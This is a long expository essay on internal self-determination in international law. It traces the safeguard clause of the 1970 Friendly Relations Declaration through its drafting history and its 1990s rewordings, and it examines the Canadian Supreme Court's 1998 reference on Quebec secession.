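# Internal Self-Determination: Participation and Autonomy Without a Right to Leave

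## Peoples, states and the two forms of self-determination

In international law, self-determination is the right of a people to decide its own political status and pursue its own economic, social and cultural development. The right belongs to groups rather than individuals, and the main international texts on it refer to "all peoples". It is best known from the end of the European colonial empires, when dozens of territories became independent states. Governments and courts usually read the right more narrowly for a people that lives inside an existing state and was never a colony. They expect such a people to exercise it within that state, through a share in government and perhaps some power to run its own affairs, and they recognise no general right to leave.

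These positions are hard to reconcile. Independence is a political status, and a people that may not choose it is hardly free to determine its status. Lawyers have dealt with this difficulty by dividing the right in two. *Internal self-determination* is a people's pursuit of its political, economic, social and cultural development within an existing state. *External self-determination* is a people's choice of its international status, which may be independence, free association with another state, integration into one, or some other status it freely chooses. On the prevailing view, every people has a claim to internal self-determination, while external self-determination is limited to colonies, peoples under foreign occupation and possibly a few extreme cases. The Supreme Court of Canada relied on this division in 1998, when it found that Quebec had no right to leave Canada unilaterally.

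### The texts and their legal force

The United Nations Charter of 1945 mentions self-determination twice. Article 1 lists friendly relations based on "the principle of equal rights and self-determination of peoples" among the organisation's purposes, and article 55 repeats the phrase to introduce the UN's economic and human rights work. The Charter is a treaty that binds every member, but its drafters called self-determination a principle without specifying its content or defining "peoples", as the Kingdom of the Netherlands (2018) pointed out in a written statement to the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court.

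The principle became a right in December 1960, when the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopted a declaration on colonialism sponsored by forty-three African and Asian countries. The United Nations yearbook chapter *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* records 89 votes in favour, none against and nine abstentions. Most of the abstainers were Western; *Internal Self-Determination in International Law* (Senaratne, 2013) lists Portugal, Spain, Belgium, France, Britain and the United States. The declaration contained a tension from the start. Under its second paragraph, all peoples "freely determine their political status", but in the sixth the Assembly condemned any attempt to disrupt a country's national unity or *territorial integrity*, which is a state's legal protection against having its territory divided or taken.

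A General Assembly resolution does not by itself bind anyone, but it can serve as evidence of customary law, the rules that arise when states generally behave in a certain way and accept that they must. The International Court of Justice treated the 1960 declaration this way in *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019), an advisory opinion on islands that Britain had detached from its colony of Mauritius before independence. The Court found that the declaration expressed a customary right, and that every state has a legal interest in protecting it. Judges Cançado Trindade and Robinson objected in a joint declaration, published with the opinion, that the Court had still made too little of the Assembly's resolutions (International Court of Justice, 2019). Because the case was about a colony, the Court did not have to settle what the customary right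 contains for anyone else.

For peoples outside the colonies, the more useful text is article 1, which is identical in the two 1966 human rights Covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. It binds the states that have joined them. The draft of the article predates the Assembly's 1960 declaration, which used the same words. During the drafting, some governments insisted that the article should reach beyond colonialism. New Zealand's delegate warned in 1957 that otherwise the right would be "a kind of constitutional fiction" for the subjects of police states. In 2018 the Dutch government took the position that article 1 refers to internal self-determination, now that decolonisation is largely over. This is one state's interpretation, and the article does not use the words "internal" or "external".

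In 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations*, usually called the Friendly Relations Declaration. Viñuales, in *The Fundamental Principles of International Law*, calls it the "canonical formulation" of seven basic principles, including self-determination. It too is a resolution, with the same indirect force. The International Court relied on it in a 1986 judgment between Nicaragua and the United States, and in 2019 the judges took it as confirmation that self-determination is customary law. The Assembly gave every state a duty to respect the right of all peoples to self-determination, and added the safeguard clause, which protects the territorial integrity of states whose government represents the whole people.

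The last of the five texts is the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Helsinki Summit, Final Act* (1975). In it, 35 states, among them the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada, accepted that all peoples "always have the right, in full freedom" to determine "their internal and external political status", and tied this to the rules on territorial integrity. It is the only one of the five to use both "internal" and "external", but it has the weakest legal force because it is a political commitment and not a treaty.

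### Peoples, states and secession

None of these texts defines a people, and the law has no settled definition. In decolonisation, the UN generally treated all the inhabitants of a colonial territory as the people, whatever their language or ethnicity. There were exceptions. According to the Dutch statement, the UN did not regard the inhabitants of Gibraltar as a people with a right to external self-determination. The Helsinki negotiators had in mind the whole population of a sovereign state and agreed to exclude national minorities. Most current controversies presuppose a broader reading, in which a people is any group that holds the right to self-determination, even if it is only part of a state's population.

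A *state* is a territory with a permanent population and a government that is not legally subordinate to any other. *Autonomy* is a people's legally protected power to decide certain matters for itself inside a larger state. Without legal protection, the central government could abolish a regional council at will and take back its powers.

In *State Practice and International Law in Relation to Unilateral Secession*, Crawford (1997) defines *secession* as the process by which a group seeks to separate from its state and create a new one on part of that state's territory. He was writing on the question that the Canadian government had put to its Supreme Court about Quebec. He distinguishes secession from a grant of independence, to which the existing state consents, but in more common usage both count as secession. *Unilateral secession* means leaving without the state's agreement or prior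 negotiation, and *negotiated secession* means leaving by an agreement reached under the state's constitution.

According to Crawford, international law before 1945 contained no right to secede and could deal with secessions without one. A government could lawfully resist a breakaway region, and other states had to stay neutral. If the rebels won firm control, other states eventually acknowledged that they had. Around 1920, a commission of jurists considered the Åland Islands, a Swedish-speaking part of Finland whose inhabitants wanted to join Sweden. The commission concluded that a national group could not separate from its state "by the simple expression of a wish". Crawford thought that this was still the law in 1997.

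### Where the two labels came from

Zanzibar is a clear example of internal self-determination. In 1964 it joined Tanganyika to form Tanzania, but kept its own government and law-making powers within the new state. Namibia, which South Africa had ruled since the First World War, is a clear example of external self-determination. It became independent in 1990, after the UN conducted elections there. Independence is the most common form of external self-determination, but the Cook Islands chose free association with New Zealand, and the Cocos Islands chose integration with Australia. The Dutch government's quick test is whether international boundaries stay the same (internal) or change (external).

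Internal self-determination can involve much less than what Zanzibar got. In 1976, India told a UN committee that the people of Jammu and Kashmir, a region Pakistan also claims, had been exercising their right of self-determination by voting in India's five general elections. The term has therefore been used both for a people having its own legislature and for its members voting in national elections.

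The 1970 Declaration does not use the labels "internal" and "external". It lists independence, association, integration and "any other political status freely determined by a people" as ways of exercising the right, and nothing in that sentence limits the list to colonies. Readers who limit it to colonies rely on the surrounding paragraphs and on how states have behaved since.

Senaratne (2021), in *A History of Internal Self-determination*, traces the division between internal and external self-determination to the 1940s and to the Dutch, who were then negotiating the independence of Indonesia. The idea that a people should have a say in its own government is far older, but the contrast was new. Chapin (1949), in *The Ambassador in the Netherlands (Chapin) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram from the American embassy in The Hague, reported that the Dutch delegation insisted on external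 self-determination for parts of the future Indonesian federation, while the federal states' delegates would "admit only internal self-determination". The Indonesians added that once they had sovereignty they would not accept any right of secession. The UN's commission suggested a compromise under which a member state of the federation, but no smaller area, could refuse to ratify the constitution and negotiate a special relationship with Indonesia and the Netherlands.

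The Dutch, who were giving up their colony, argued for a right to leave the new federation, and the Indonesians argued against it. A federation whose members could leave and keep their ties to the Netherlands would have preserved some Dutch influence, while a new state of many islands had good reason to fear breaking up.

The Dutch took the distinction to the UN in 1957, where they expressed surprise that other delegations were talking only about colonies, and later to the Helsinki negotiations. *The Dutch fight alone* (Lamberti, 2023) reconstructs those negotiations from the Dutch foreign ministry's files. The Soviets held that a people uses its right once, and that the Eastern Europeans had already done so by choosing socialism. The Dutch wanted a right to "choose, develop, adapt or change" a political system, but neither France nor West Germany would support them. The Soviet ambassador,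 Lev Mendelevitch, offered to keep the verb "determine" but put it in the Russian imperfective, which is used for ongoing actions. The Dutch declined because they expected endless disputes over translation. In November 1974 the negotiators settled on "always" and "when and as they wish", which served the same purpose.

At Helsinki, "internal" self-determination meant a whole nation's freedom to change its regime. Canada, Spain and Yugoslavia could accept the wording because it promised nothing to their minorities. Later writers have used the word for minority autonomy, which is close to what those governments had made sure to exclude. Partly for this reason, Senaratne (2014), in *A critical exploration of internal self-determination under international law*, calls the division between internal and external self-determination artificial. He argues that a minority people should be able to choose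 the internal form once its right to self-determination is recognised, and should not be given it as a substitute for that recognition. His view has some support in the 1960 declaration and the Covenants, which do not divide the right, but the division has remained a fairly accurate description of what states will accept.

### Why colonies could leave

Colonies are an exception because, under the 1970 Declaration, a colony's territory has "a status separate and distinct from the territory of the State administering it" until its people have exercised their right to self-determination. A colony's independence therefore did not divide the administering state's own territory in the sense that the law protects, so it did not conflict with territorial integrity, even where that state objected. Crawford counted nearly 100 former colonial territories that had become independent and joined the UN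 by 1997, the great majority by agreement.

In 1960, one day after its declaration on colonialism, the General Assembly adopted a test for what counted as a colony. A territory qualified if it was geographically separate from the country administering it and ethnically or culturally distinct. Lawyers call this the "salt water" theory because in practice almost every territory that qualified lay across a sea. Peoples whom an empire had reached overland mostly did not qualify. In Crawford's view, Chechnya, which was fighting for independence from Russia in the 1990s, could gain it only in the old way, by winning the war.

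Crawford gives a reason for treating colonised peoples differently, though the distinction looks arbitrary and probably is arbitrary to a people it excludes. The rule for colonies was meant to put their peoples on an equal footing with all others. A colony that became independent then exercised its right by controlling its own state, which territorial integrity now protected. A colony that joined another state shared in that state's self-determination on equal terms. On this account, a people inside an ordinary state already has what decolonisation was meant to deliver. That is convincing only to the extent that the people does share in government on equal terms.

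The same reasoning kept colonies undivided. The people was the population of the whole territory, so part of that population normally could not choose a separate status. When the rest of the Comoros became independent in 1975, the inhabitants of the island of Mayotte wished to stay under French administration, and the General Assembly opposed them. The colonial power could not keep part of the territory for itself either. In the Chagos case, the judges found that Britain had detached the islands in 1965 without the free and genuine consent of the people of Mauritius, and had to end its administration of them. The UN did accept partition where the inhabitants clearly wanted it, as when the Ellice Islands separated from the Gilbert Islands after a referendum and became Tuvalu.

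The texts leave open what a people that was never a colony may claim within its state. Klabbers (2019), commenting on the Chagos opinion, thinks that outside decolonisation little remains except a right to be heard and taken seriously when one's fate is at stake. Zanzibar's arrangement includes much more than that. It is also uncertain whether such a people may ever leave. The Dutch government holds that it may, as a last resort, after grave and persistent violations, but Crawford found no right of unilateral secession outside the colonial context. Somebody also has to decide whether a group is a people, whether its government represents it and whether conditions are bad enough to justify leaving. For the colonies, the General Assembly did much of this. It listed 74 territories in 1946, added others later, and oversaw many of the votes on their future. No comparable list exists for peoples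 inside states, and the government with the most to lose is usually the first to rule on their claims.

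## The 1970 clause that protects states with representative governments

The main texts contain very little about what a government owes a people inside its borders. Most of it is in one sentence of the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration, known as the safeguard clause. That sentence is mainly about territory, and it mentions government only to describe the states whose territory it protects. Lawyers have nevertheless used it to argue that every state has a duty to represent all its people, and that a state that fails to do so may lawfully lose part of its territory. The drafting records support the first claim fairly well and the second much less, although the argument for the second is better than it first appears.

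### The wording

The official text, in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the Sixth Committee* (1970), has eight paragraphs on self-determination, and the safeguard clause is the seventh. It provides that nothing in the six paragraphs before it "shall be construed as authorizing or encouraging" certain actions. In those paragraphs, the Assembly declared that all peoples may freely determine their political status and listed independence as one way of doing so. The clause does not forbid secession, but a region that declares independence cannot cite those six paragraphs as its authority.

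The clause covers actions that would break up "sovereign and independent States" or damage their territory or unity, even "in part", so the loss of one province is enough. Colonies fall outside the protection because the sixth paragraph gives them a separate status.

The Assembly extended this protection only to sovereign states "conducting themselves in compliance with the principle" of self-determination "as described above". Read literally, this condition is demanding, because the paragraphs before the clause include a duty to promote human rights and a duty not to deprive peoples of self-determination by force. But the clause then describes such states as "thus possessed of a government representing the whole people belonging to the territory". "Thus" could mean that a representative government is a result of compliance, evidence of it, or all that compliance requires. On the last reading,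 a state with such a government meets the condition whatever else it does, and the words "as described above" add almost nothing.

The clause ends with "without distinction as to race, creed or colour", and the grammar allows two readings of these words. They may define representation, so that a government represents the whole people as long as it excludes nobody on these three grounds. Or representation may require more than this, and exclusion on these grounds is only the worst way to fall short of it.

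The eighth paragraph has no condition. It requires every state to refrain from "any action aimed at the partial or total disruption" of another state's national unity and territorial integrity, regardless of how the other state treats its inhabitants. In 1970 the rule protected South Africa, where only white people could vote for the national parliament, as much as it protected Canada. The condition in the seventh paragraph does not limit this rule, because the seventh paragraph applies only to the paragraphs before it.

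The eighth paragraph binds only states, in their dealings with other states. It therefore forbids a neighbour from engineering a secession but puts no duty on the people who want to secede. Even on the reading most favourable to secession, a badly governed people might be free to leave while every foreign government remained bound not to break up the state on their behalf.

The fifth paragraph contains a partial exception. Peoples that a state forcibly deprives of self-determination may seek and receive outside support "in accordance with the purposes and principles of the Charter". The closing statements in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Special Committee on Principles of International Law* (1970) show that the drafters disagreed about what kind of support this allowed. Kenya's delegate said that it could include arms, while Britain's delegate said that states could not give military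 help "in Non-Self-Governing Territories or elsewhere".

At the end of the Declaration, the UN General Assembly added that each of its seven principles should be read in the context of the others, and that nothing in it prejudices the rights of peoples under the Charter. These provisions do little to settle a dispute between a government that relies on the principle of sovereign equality, which makes a state's territorial integrity "inviolable", and a people that relies on the self-determination paragraphs.

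### From "all distinct peoples" to "the whole people"

A special committee of thirty-one states drafted the Declaration between 1966 and 1970, taking over from a smaller committee that had begun in 1964. The larger committee worked by consensus, which, as Kenya's delegate complained in 1969, gave every member a veto. The need for consensus probably explains much of the clause's obscurity.

The United Kingdom's *Draft Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* (1967) contained the idea of a test for governments. Britain still had colonies and an obvious interest in a principle that made demands on other states too. Under its draft, every state had to implement self-determination "with regard to the peoples within its jurisdiction". The principle applied to colonies, trust territories, zones of military occupation and any territory "geographically distinct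 and ethnically or culturally diverse" from the rest of the state that administered it. The last category was close to the Assembly's 1960 test for a colony, except that a territory needed only to be geographically "distinct", not "separate". A mountain region or a province not cut off by sea might have qualified.

Under the draft, a sovereign state with a representative government "effectively functioning as such to all distinct peoples" in its territory would count as conforming to the principle "as regards those peoples". One therefore had to ask first whether a region was distinct enough to qualify, and then whether the state's government effectively represented the people who lived there. If it did, they had no further claim; otherwise, the principle applied to their region.

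The United Kingdom's draft is less clear about what the peoples of distinct regions could have demanded under an unrepresentative government. It listed independence, free association and integration as outcomes for colonies, trust territories and occupied zones, but not for distinct regions, whose peoples would have had only a general right "freely to determine their political status". Still, the draft explicitly attached a consequence to unrepresentative government.

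The ban on disrupting other states has a different origin. Britain included it but, in its index of sources, credited the wording to a 1966 proposal by thirteen states. All were African or Asian except Yugoslavia. Most were recently independent, with borders drawn by colonial powers, and they had good reason to want a rule without conditions. By the end of the 1969 session, the committee had agreed on the wording of the ban but on nothing about the test for governments.

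The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Special Committee on Principles of International Law* (1969) explains why in its summary of that year's debate, which leaves most speakers unnamed. Several delegates wanted "peoples" to have its broadest sense, whether or not the people lived in a colony. One pointed out that after the last colony became independent, there would still be peoples conscious of their religious, ethnic, cultural or linguistic differences. Others replied that giving self-determination to every tribal, racial, ethnic and religious group would be "carrying the principle to an absurd extreme", and that the committee had no business judging how well sovereign governments governed. They accepted that an ethnic group would have a right to rebel if a state really did discriminate against it, but held that this would be a domestic matter. On the other side, one delegate argued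 that a right to secede would strengthen a multinational state because its peoples would then belong to it voluntarily.

The committee's 1969 report listed the question under two headings, points IX and X, but the committee had not agreed to include anything under either. Point X was the British list of territories, which included distinct regions. Point IX held two rival texts. One was the British sentence about "all distinct peoples". The other left out these peoples and protected states instead. Under it, states with "a representative government" would count as complying with the principle, and nothing in the Declaration would legitimize any action aimed at disrupting them. The word "Democratic" stood in square brackets before "States" because delegates had not agreed on it.

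Italy preferred the rival text. Its delegate thought the phrase "all peoples" too vague for a legal instrument and said that the principle could not apply to situations that traditionally belonged to a state's domestic affairs. During informal talks in February 1970, one government again suggested a version referring to states with "a democratic government", and another asked for a government "representative of all distinct peoples". Italy then submitted a replacement for both points. Under its text, states with a government "representing the whole of their population" would count as complying with the principle "as regards that population". The text also said that nothing in the earlier paragraphs would authorise any action that impaired the territorial integrity or political unity of "such States".

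Lebanon proposed adding the words "including the indigenous population and without distinction as to race, creed or colour" after "population". The phrase about race, creed and colour was already in the British draft of 1967, where it applied to the right that a state owed to the peoples within its jurisdiction. Lebanon moved it into the description of the government. The UN General Assembly's 1970 report does not explain "indigenous population". The committee was preoccupied with southern Africa and the Middle East, so the term more likely meant the native inhabitants of territories under settler rule than what the UN now calls indigenous peoples.

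In April 1970 several delegates objected to the idea of such a clause. One found a clause like Italy's unacceptable because self-determination was inalienable and because it would weaken the other principles that protected territorial integrity. The delegate also said that the internal side of secession was a matter for each state's constitutional law. Another wanted to drop point X, and thought that point IX served little purpose and could hinder self-determination.

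A supporter of the clause answered that the Declaration needed an explicit safeguard because constitutional law could not protect a state at the international level, where the Declaration would apply. The supporter argued that the existing bans on force and intervention were not enough either, because they were rules between states, while the principle of self-determination gave rights to peoples. The supporter also warned that since nobody had defined "people", anybody could invoke the principle for any group and use it to break up a state.

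This exchange matters for the later argument. The objector saw that a conditional protection might undermine the unconditional ones, but the committee went ahead with the clause. The supporter argued that the clause was needed because, without it, the other paragraphs might be read as giving rights to groups inside states.

A working group chaired by Canada settled the matter. Italy's delegate later credited the wording to eight governments: Canada, Nigeria, the United Arab Republic (Egypt), Lebanon, the United States, the Soviet Union, Syria and India. They kept the second half of Lebanon's amendment but left out the mention of the indigenous population. They also changed "population" to "people belonging to the territory", which Poland's delegate said took account of the existing situations in the Near East and Africa. "Belonging to" can cover inhabitants whom the government does not count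 as citizens, and perhaps people it has driven out, so the new wording may have preserved some of what Lebanon wanted.

The eight governments also reversed the relationship between representative government and compliance. In Italy's version, a state with a representative government counted as complying and was therefore protected. The final text requires the state to be complying already, and "thus" representative, which turns a presumption in the state's favour into a condition it has to meet. This change is the main reason the clause can be read against a state. The committee's report does not explain it, and it may have been only an attempt to fit two sentences into one.

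The change from "all distinct peoples" to "the whole people" was a larger loss. Under the British draft, a state could contain several peoples, and its government had to represent each of them. The final clause refers to only one people per territory. It covers a smaller people, if at all, only as individuals whom the government must not exclude because of race or religion.

Suppose that one people makes up 80 per cent of a state's voters and another, living mostly in one region, makes up 20 per cent. Everyone votes on equal terms, and the smaller people loses every vote it cares about. On a natural reading, this government represents the whole people without distinction of race, creed or colour. The British wording, unlike the final clause, would have required asking whether it was also "effectively functioning" as a representative government to both peoples. That is much less obvious, and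 autonomy for the region would have been one way to strengthen the case that it was.

The drafters also removed the word "effectively", the list of distinct territories and the duty to let peoples within the state determine their political status. The 1970 text therefore no longer recognised, as the British text had, that a state might contain peoples with separate claims. Even the British text gave minorities limited protection, since a government could still argue that it already represented everybody.

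### Which governments fail the test

On the narrow reading, a government fails the clause's test only if it excludes part of the population because of race, colour or religion. Rhodesia and South Africa were the obvious examples. In Rhodesia, a white minority government had declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule, and in South Africa, apartheid denied the black majority any vote for parliament. Only South Africa fits the clause exactly, because the UN still regarded Rhodesia as a British colony and not as a sovereign state whose territory the clause could protect.

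The Italian lawyer Antonio Cassese took the narrow view in *Self-Determination of Peoples* (1995). He argued that "creed" means religious belief and not political opinion, and that the clause therefore concerns only racial and religious groups to which a government denies equal access to political power. On this reading, the clause protects neither a people that differs from the majority by language alone nor the subjects of a dictatorship that oppresses everyone equally.

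The drafting history mostly favours this view. Proposals before the committee in 1969 and again in February 1970 included the word "democratic", but the committee did not adopt it. The Soviet Union helped to write the final text and is very unlikely to have accepted a requirement of competitive elections. Several other members were one-party or military states. The members therefore did not all take "representing" to mean that voters could remove the government.

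The broad reading treats representation as a requirement in its own right. A government must actually represent every part of the population, and a state can fail this test without any law that mentions race or religion. The best textual support for this reading is the phrase "as described above", which brings in the right of all peoples to pursue their economic, social and cultural development and the duty to promote human rights. A government that formally admits everyone but keeps one people permanently out of power, or suppresses its language, would not meet these requirements.

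Some of the closing statements in the UN General Assembly's 1970 report also go beyond racial exclusion. The American delegate said that self-determination was a universal right and that the text obliged states to have a government "representing all the relevant people". The French delegate called it a permanent right, which states had to keep respecting after a people had used it. Neither delegate mentioned race in this connection, but they also didn't say which people were relevant or how a government should represent them.

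The committee's decision to drop the phrase "all distinct peoples" counts against the broad reading, which depends on that meaning. Supporters can reply that a government cannot represent the whole people if it ignores one of the peoples that make it up, and the Canadian Supreme Court wrote of a state's "people or peoples" when it considered Quebec in 1998. That may be the better principle, but the narrow reading has more evidence behind it as an account of what states accepted in 1970.

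### What a state loses by failing it

Many writers argue that if the clause protects the territorial integrity of states with representative governments, then a state without one loses that protection, and a people it excludes may secede. Lawyers call this an argument *a contrario*, which infers that the opposite of a rule holds in cases the rule does not mention.

If the Declaration does not authorise breaking up a state whose government is representative, it does not follow that it authorises breaking up a state whose government is unrepresentative. Suppose a police manual stated that nothing in its earlier chapters allowed officers to search the home of a person with no criminal record. Officers could not conclude that they may search the home of anyone who has one, because an earlier chapter would have to give them that power.

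The example also shows how a defender of the inference can improve it, by arguing that the right to leave comes from earlier paragraphs of the Declaration. Under the first, all peoples have the right freely to determine their political status, and under the fourth, independence is one way to exercise that right. On this argument, the clause removes the right to leave where the government is representative and leaves it in place where the government is not. The argument contains no logical mistake, but it depends on whether "all peoples" includes groups inside existing states.

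The usual reply to the logical objection is that if the Declaration authorises secession from no state at all, the drafters had no reason to limit the protection to some states. They could have stopped after "sovereign and independent States", as India would surely have preferred. Its delegate said that self-determination was not meant for sovereign states, for any region that belonged to one, or for "a section of a people or nation". He claimed that the Declaration recognised this, but the wording he had accepted was more qualified.

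The Canadian delegate's account of the clause fits the condition better, and it has some weight because Canada had chaired the working group. He said it had been essential to state "against whom and under what conditions" peoples might invoke their rights, and under what conditions they might not. He wanted to prevent the break-up of states in which different communities had long lived together successfully and peacefully. France's delegate similarly said that exercising the right must not destroy what already existed, if it met the requirements of the principle. Neither said that a state failing the requirements could be broken up, but both chose words that left the possibility open.

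The Dutch delegate said that arguments *a contrario* were generally dubious in international law and would be "inadmissible" for this Declaration. Different groups of members had negotiated different passages at different sessions, he said, and the result was full of overlaps, inconsistencies, gaps and redundancies. No one had gone over it as a legal text. His objection weakens the argument from idleness in particular, which assumes that the drafters included no unnecessary words. The Dutch government later accepted secession as a last resort, so its delegate's objection in 1970 was to this way of reading the text and not necessarily to the conclusion.

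The condition matters even if it never justifies a secession, because it sets out what governments must do to comply with self-determination. The American delegate read it this way when he derived from it an obligation on states to have a representative government. Italy's delegate welcomed the idea that a representative government fulfils the principle. On this reading, a government that is not representative breaches a duty, and other states may criticise it or press it to change. The remedy that fits the breach is to give the excluded people a part in government.

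South Africa, the clearest case, failed the clause's test of representative government on any reading, but the General Assembly did not conclude that its territory could be divided. When the government declared the Transkei, one of its black "homelands", independent in 1976, the Assembly rejected the declaration as invalid and condemned the homelands policy as an attempt to destroy the country's territorial integrity. The case is imperfect evidence, because the homelands were the government's own project and most black South Africans wanted to govern the whole country. But it shows that the Assembly could defend a state's territory while denying that its government represented the people.

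Some lawyers conclude that the clause has no bearing on any right to secede. They read it as protecting certain states without affecting the rest, whose territory the eighth paragraph and the general law still protect against other states. Crawford's survey of state practice supports this view, since he found no right of unilateral secession outside the colonies. But Cassese, who had narrowed the test to race and religion, thought the clause might allow secession in an extreme case, when a government persistently excluded a racial or religious group, grossly violated its basic rights and left no prospect of a peaceful solution within the state. He added these conditions, which are not in the text, to make the inference safe.

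The law may also be neutral on whether an excluded people can leave. Britain's delegate took this view of the Charter, for another purpose, when he said that it neither gave a people a right of rebellion nor denied it one. Applied to the clause, this means that an unrepresentative state loses an assurance about how to read the six preceding paragraphs, but the people it excludes gains no permission to leave. The wording of 1970 seems to support no more than this. Any right to leave would have to come from the meaning of "all peoples" or from what states have done since.

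### The change of wording in 1993 and 1995

Two declarations in the 1990s repeated the clause with a different ending. The World Conference on Human Rights, at which 171 states were represented, adopted the Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action by consensus in June 1993. The General Assembly adopted the second declaration in October 1995, for the UN's fiftieth anniversary. Both keep the protection for states that comply with the principle of self-determination and have a government representing the whole people, but they replace the 1970 phrase "without distinction as to race, creed or colour" with "without distinction of any kind".

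Supporters of the broad reading think this removes the main objection to it, because a government that excludes people for their language, ethnicity, region or political opinions now fails the test as clearly as one that excludes them for their race. The dates also support their reading. South Africa held its first election with universal suffrage in April 1994, so the Assembly could have dropped the condition in 1995 if it had been aimed only at apartheid. Instead, the Assembly kept the condition and widened it.

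On the other side, lawyers can point out that "without distinction of any kind" is a standard human rights phrase, used in article 2 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 to protect individuals against discrimination. On this reading, its use in 1993 and 1995 strengthens the duty to treat citizens equally but does not bring back "all distinct peoples". Both texts also keep "the whole people" in the singular. A state where every citizen has an equal vote but one people is always outvoted would still seem to meet the clause's condition.

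The new texts do not settle the inverse inference either. In both, the clause comes shortly after a sentence recognising the right of peoples to take "legitimate action" to realise their self-determination. This placement makes the clause look more like an exception to a right, which supports the view that the right survives when the exception does not apply. But the same passages refer to the particular situation of peoples under colonial rule, other alien domination or foreign occupation, and they require the action to comply with the Charter. Neither document mentions secession from an independent state and, like the 1970 text, neither is a treaty.

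Widening the test makes the inference harder to accept. Few states risked losing their protection when only racial and religious exclusion counted, but if any distinction is enough, a great many do, including one-party states and states that restrict women's political rights. It is hard to believe that their governments agreed by consensus to make their own territory divisible. Secession would also often fail to remedy the exclusion. For example, a country that bars women from voting does not represent its whole people, but dividing its territory would not give women the vote.

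Defenders of the inference can answer that only the severe exclusion of a people should count. That limit is sensible, but it comes from the theory of *remedial secession*, under which a people that is gravely oppressed or shut out of government may leave as a last resort. Neither the 1993 nor the 1995 declaration contains this limit.

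## Why the Canadian Supreme Court found no right to leave unilaterally

In 1998 Canada's Supreme Court applied the safeguard clause and its 1990s versions to the dispute over whether Quebec, a mostly French-speaking province of about seven million people, could leave Canada unilaterally. The nine judges agreed that it could not. They did not decide whether a people shut out of government may secede, and they wrote very little about what Canada owed Quebec inside the federation.

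The Supreme Court of Canada's advisory opinion in *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998) now carries weight well beyond Canada. Britain's Supreme Court drew on it for international law when it ruled on a Scottish independence referendum in 2022, a judgment that *Le Scotland Act Reference* (2023) examines. *Secession and the Virtues* defends the opinion and claims that it applies universally. The opinion's conclusion is well founded, but parts of its reasoning are weaker than its reputation suggests.

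### The 1995 vote and the questions to the Court

On 30 October 1995, 50.58 per cent of Quebec's voters rejected independence (Lombart, 2003, *Le droit à l'autodétermination des Québécois dans le cadre fédéral canadien*). The result would have been reversed if about six in every thousand voters had switched sides. EFA (2021), a European party of autonomist and pro-independence movements, counts this as Quebec's third referendum on self-determination, after those of 1980 and 1992.

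The dispute was partly about Canada's constitution. In 1982 Canada took over the power to amend it from the British Parliament and added a charter of rights. The federal government and the nine other provinces had settled the terms without Quebec. Two later attempts to win Quebec's agreement failed. The Meech Lake Accord of 1987 would have recognised Quebec as a "distinct society", but two provincial legislatures did not ratify it by the 1990 deadline. In 1992 voters rejected the second, the Charlottetown Accord, with 56.68 per cent against it in Quebec and 54.3 per cent in Canada as a whole.

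In September 1996 the federal government put three questions to the Supreme Court in a reference, a procedure that lets it ask for a legal opinion without a lawsuit. It asked whether Quebec's institutions could take the province out of Canada unilaterally under the Canadian constitution, whether international law gave them a right to do so, in particular through self-determination, and which law would prevail in Canada if the two conflicted.

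Quebec's government refused to take part. When a lawyer went to court to stop the 1995 vote, Jacques Parizeau, then premier, had said that letting judges decide whether Quebecers could vote would be "contrary to our whole democratic system". Because Quebec would not take part, the Court appointed a lawyer, André Joli-Cœur, as *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court") to present the case for a unilateral right to secede. Toope (1999), in *Self-determination—Canada—Quebec*, points out that the amicus did not "represent" Quebec.

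The amicus first argued that the Court should not answer the questions. The judges replied that they were only advising the federal government on the powers of a Canadian province, not acting as an arbiter between sovereign states. That is a reasonable answer on jurisdiction, but it is less reassuring to anyone who doubts the Court's neutrality, since the federal government asked the questions and appoints all nine judges.

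### The answer on international law

The judges began by noting that international law does not specifically grant parts of a state the right to secede unilaterally, which experts on both sides accepted (paragraph 111). Supporters of such a right could still argue that the law permits whatever it does not prohibit, or that other states must accept a secession when a people brings it about by exercising its right of self-determination.

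The amicus, the lawyer whose job was to argue for secession, submitted that the right to self-determination did not apply to Quebec's situation within Canada, whatever the result of a referendum. The judges agreed. Because he conceded the issue that matters most for internal self-determination, they never had to answer a full case from him that Canada was denying Quebec self-determination.

The Court considered the argument that unilateral secession is allowed because international law does not prohibit it. It found that international law contains "neither a right of unilateral secession nor the explicit denial of such a right" (paragraph 112). But it thought a denial was partly implicit, because a law that allows secession in exceptional circumstances presumably does not allow it in ordinary ones. It added that international law largely leaves the creation of a new state to the domestic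 law of the existing one. Since unilateral secession would violate Canada's constitution, the Court thought international law would probably accept that it was unlawful, unless self-determination required otherwise.

The judges offered thin support for this important deference to domestic law, citing two pages of a 1963 book by Robert Jennings, a British international lawyer. Crawford, the federal government's own expert, described the law differently, though his view does not give Quebec a right to leave either. In his account, a government may insist that a region follow the constitution, but international law has traditionally treated a successful secession as a fact, regardless of whether the old state's law allowed it.

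In the judges' view, a group can be a "people" even if it is only part of a state's population (paragraph 124). They reasoned that if the word covered only whole populations, the right to self-determination would largely duplicate the protection states already have and could not serve its remedial purpose. Stephen Scott, a lawyer for several interveners in the case, took the stricter view that the right belongs only to the whole people of a state and to colonial peoples. The phrase "the whole people" in the 1970 Declaration leaves some room for his reading, but Crawford also thought that usage was moving towards the broader meaning.

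The judges noted that much of Quebec's population shares a language and culture, as do other groups in Quebec and Canada. But they did not decide whether there was a Quebec people, or whether it would include everyone in the province or only some of them (paragraph 125). Lombart, by contrast, treats the Québécois as a people with a right of self-determination. Quebec's legislature made the same claim in a statute in December 2000.

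Indigenous organisations, including the Grand Council of the Crees, intervened because their peoples occupy much of northern Quebec. If Quebecers could leave Canada because they were a people, the Crees could use the same argument to leave Quebec. The judges acknowledged the importance of these concerns, and of where a seceding Quebec's borders would run, but saw no need to resolve either because Quebec had no unilateral right to leave and any negotiations over secession would have to take Indigenous interests into account (paragraph 139).

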